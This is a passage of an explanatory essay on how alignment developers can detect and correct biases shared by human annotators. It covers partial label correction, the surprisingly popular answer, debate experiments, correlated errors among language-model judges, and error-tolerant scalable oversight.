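The correction is noisy because it depends on only 50 items. If the gap varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20, the squared error in its average is about 400/50, or 8. When the gap is small, it can be better to add only part of it. Let $B$ be the true average gap and $a$ the share of the measured gap that the developer adds. If the cheap set is so large that its own noise hardly matters, the expected squared error is

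$$(1-a)^2B^2 + 8a^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } a = \frac{B^2}{B^2+8}$$

The developer should add 93% of a gap of 10, but only a third of a gap of 2. For the gap of 2, adding a third gives an expected squared error of 2.7, compared with 8 for the full correction and 4 for none. A partial correction leaves some bias, which is worth accepting if it reduces the error from noise by more.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to training. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model so that it fits the labels better. Their method combines three gradients:

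$$\hat{g} = a\,g_{\text{trusted}} + b\,g_{\text{cheap, large set}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{cheap, small set}}$$

The first and third use the same small set of items, once with trusted labels and once with cheap ones. Setting $b = 1$ gives the partial correction described above. The remaining bias is $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is now the bias in the gradient from cheap labels, so $b$ affects only the noise. Since $B$ is not known in advance, the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training. Earlier methods kept $a$ at 1 to avoid bias, so they could not eliminate the noise from the small set.

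In a synthetic test, the true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features, and a simulated teacher used weights shifted in one fixed direction. This shift is a shared bias because extra labels from the teacher repeat it. The model had 50 trusted pairs and 5,000 pairs labeled by the teacher. When the teacher's bias was small, ABC-Align did nearly as well as training on the teacher's labels alone, and better than the unbiased corrections. As the bias grew, the method relied more on the 50 trusted pairs and its accuracy declined gradually.

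Frankel and colleagues also tested ABC-Align on the Skywork preference data, with human labels for 5% of the pairs and a small reward model as the teacher. The teacher agreed with people 82% of the time. ABC-Align reached 76% accuracy, against 72% for the best alternative and 66% for the human labels alone. It also gained 5 points over human labels alone when the teacher agreed with people only half the time. Such a teacher's labels contain almost no information about people's choices, so part of the advantage may come from steadier training.

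These tests corrected a machine's bias and treated the human labels as the truth. If people share an omission bias and the AI teacher doesn't, the same method would teach the model the human bias and treat the teacher's better labels as errors. To correct a bias that people share, a developer needs trusted labels from another source, such as philosophers, doctors, annotators who have compared many cases, or a written rule. The result can be no better than that source. Suppose the target in the example above were 75 and the trusted annotators averaged 70 because they had a third of the ordinary annotators' bias. The corrected average would be 70, and buying more trusted labels would not bring it closer to 75.

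### Allowing for what annotators don't know

A developer may know that annotators are unreliable on certain questions even without knowing the answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's choices are likely to match their real preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to make mistakes, models using the adjusted formula gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

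Take the earlier example in which annotators flipped 40% of labels about lives saved but only 10% of labels about tone. A developer who knew those rates could reverse the formula for random flips. If $p'$ is the observed share and $e$ the flip rate, the share without flips is

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Lives and tone would then get equal weight again, as they should in that example.

The same correction makes matters worse if the errors mostly go in one direction. In the biased dataset from the section on reward models, 57% of labels favoured inaction, although acting was better. A developer who assumed that a fifth of those labels were random flips would conclude that about 62% of annotators really preferred inaction, and inaction's lead in reward would grow from 0.3 to about 0.5. Correcting the bias requires a term for its direction and a reason from outside the dataset for choosing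 that term's size.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to get more information from annotators. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Their method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois, and 65% say yes. Those who say yes have no reason to doubt their answer, so they expect 90% of others to agree. The 35% who know that the capital is Springfield also know that the mistake is easy to make, so they expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction is about 85%. Since fewer people said yes than predicted, the rule picks "no", which is correct despite the majority's error.

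The rule works here because a minority knows both the answer and why others will miss it. If nobody knew about Springfield, the rule could not identify it as the answer. A minority can also understand the majority's view and still be wrong. People who believe that vaccines contain tracking chips know how unusual their belief is. If 10% of a crowd held that belief and the crowd predicted, on average, that 3% would, the rule would select it as the correct answer.

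For the vaccine that kills 7 children and saves 10, the rule's recommendation would depend on people's guesses about public opinion. With 70% refusing, the rule would recommend the vaccine if people predicted that 80% would refuse, and recommend refusing if they predicted 60%. People who accept the vaccine and people who refuse it both know the death counts, and each group probably knows that the other exists. The group that predicts opinion better may just read more surveys.

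### Argument, discussion and mixed crowds

Arguments may correct some shared mistakes that averaging leaves in place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers while a judge decided between them. The study collected 507 decisions from human judges, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic version, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve.

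Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of small groups. After the debate, the majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when more confident judges' answers counted for more. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Researchers set up panels of AI judges and instructed each judge to start from a true or a false belief. When every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, voting preserved the majority's false belief, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies discussed the question, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. Judges who started with the true belief gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who started with the false belief adopted the correct answer in 17.7%. But discussion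 raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models.

These were questions of fact, and a judge who doesn't know a fact can learn it from a debate. The annotators who refuse the vaccine already know how many children will die. A debate could show them a mirrored version of the choice or the drawbacks of their principle, but the study offers no evidence that this would change their minds.

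The best direct demonstration that averaging keeps a shared social bias is an experiment in which people judged whether news headlines were real or had been altered by swapping the groups they mentioned. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, gave the same task to 18 language models. On genuine headlines, people rated good news about White people as more believable than good news about African Americans, by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging eight people's answers raised accuracy from 55% to 61% but left the gap at 0.17.

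Replacing people with language models would not have solved the problem. The models were more accurate than the average person, but averaging eight of them left a gap of 0.24. The models also tended to fail on the same headlines. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with a statistic that is 0 when one judge's success is independent of another's and 1 when two judges' errors overlap as much as possible. The statistic averaged 0.39 between people and 0.86 between models. A developer who collects AI labels from several companies may therefore get much less independent evidence than they would expect from the number of models.

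Groups that mixed people and models did best. In groups of eight with about four strong models and the rest people, accuracy reached 81% and the gap shrank to 0.04 when each member's weight varied with the type of headline. The method learned these weights from headlines whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Without such labels, a mixed group can only take a plain average, which still had a gap of more than 0.2.

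### Does thinking longer help?

Giving annotators more time seems likely to reduce careless errors, but it may strengthen a belief they share. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people check an AI system's answers by researching them online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

The evidence on whether reflection corrects omission bias is indirect and not very encouraging. Most students in Spranca and colleagues' study still judged the act worse than the omission after comparing both endings, and Baron and Ritov doubted that awareness of the effect would remove it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced inaction in the OMIT dilemmas, but this was tested only on language models. If people keep the judgment after careful thought, the developer still can't tell whether it is a bias or a value.

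### Living with errors nobody can locate

Since shared errors are hard to find, developers might instead build a system that tolerates a limited number of them. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without assuming anything about which ones. An AI system's argument would count as safe to accept only if it still held up after an opponent changed any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers. This covers systematic errors as well as random ones, because the opponent can concentrate the changes on one kind of question.

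The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions we count. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, and all of these errors involve choices between acting and not acting. A system that learned to build its arguments from the questions people get wrong would receive a wrong answer almost every time, even though people's error rate on ordinary questions was within the 1% limit. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions a trained system asks, but may not know which questions people ordinarily face.

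In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions that have no answer key. With a key, if people got 300 randomly chosen questions right, their error rate would probably be below 1%. He also worried that the limit on the opponent might be too loose. The questions that bear on any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so an opponent who can change 1% of the answers might be able to change every relevant one.

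One reply offered two ways to choose $\varepsilon$. The first is to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often ordinary judges disagree with them. This would catch misread numbers and missing facts, but if the experts also believed that a doctor who gives the vaccine is to blame for the deaths, they would mark all 700 refusals as correct. The second is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which the reply concedes "isn't amazing". This finds the largest error rate a developer can guard against while the system still makes useful progress, which may be smaller than the real error rate.
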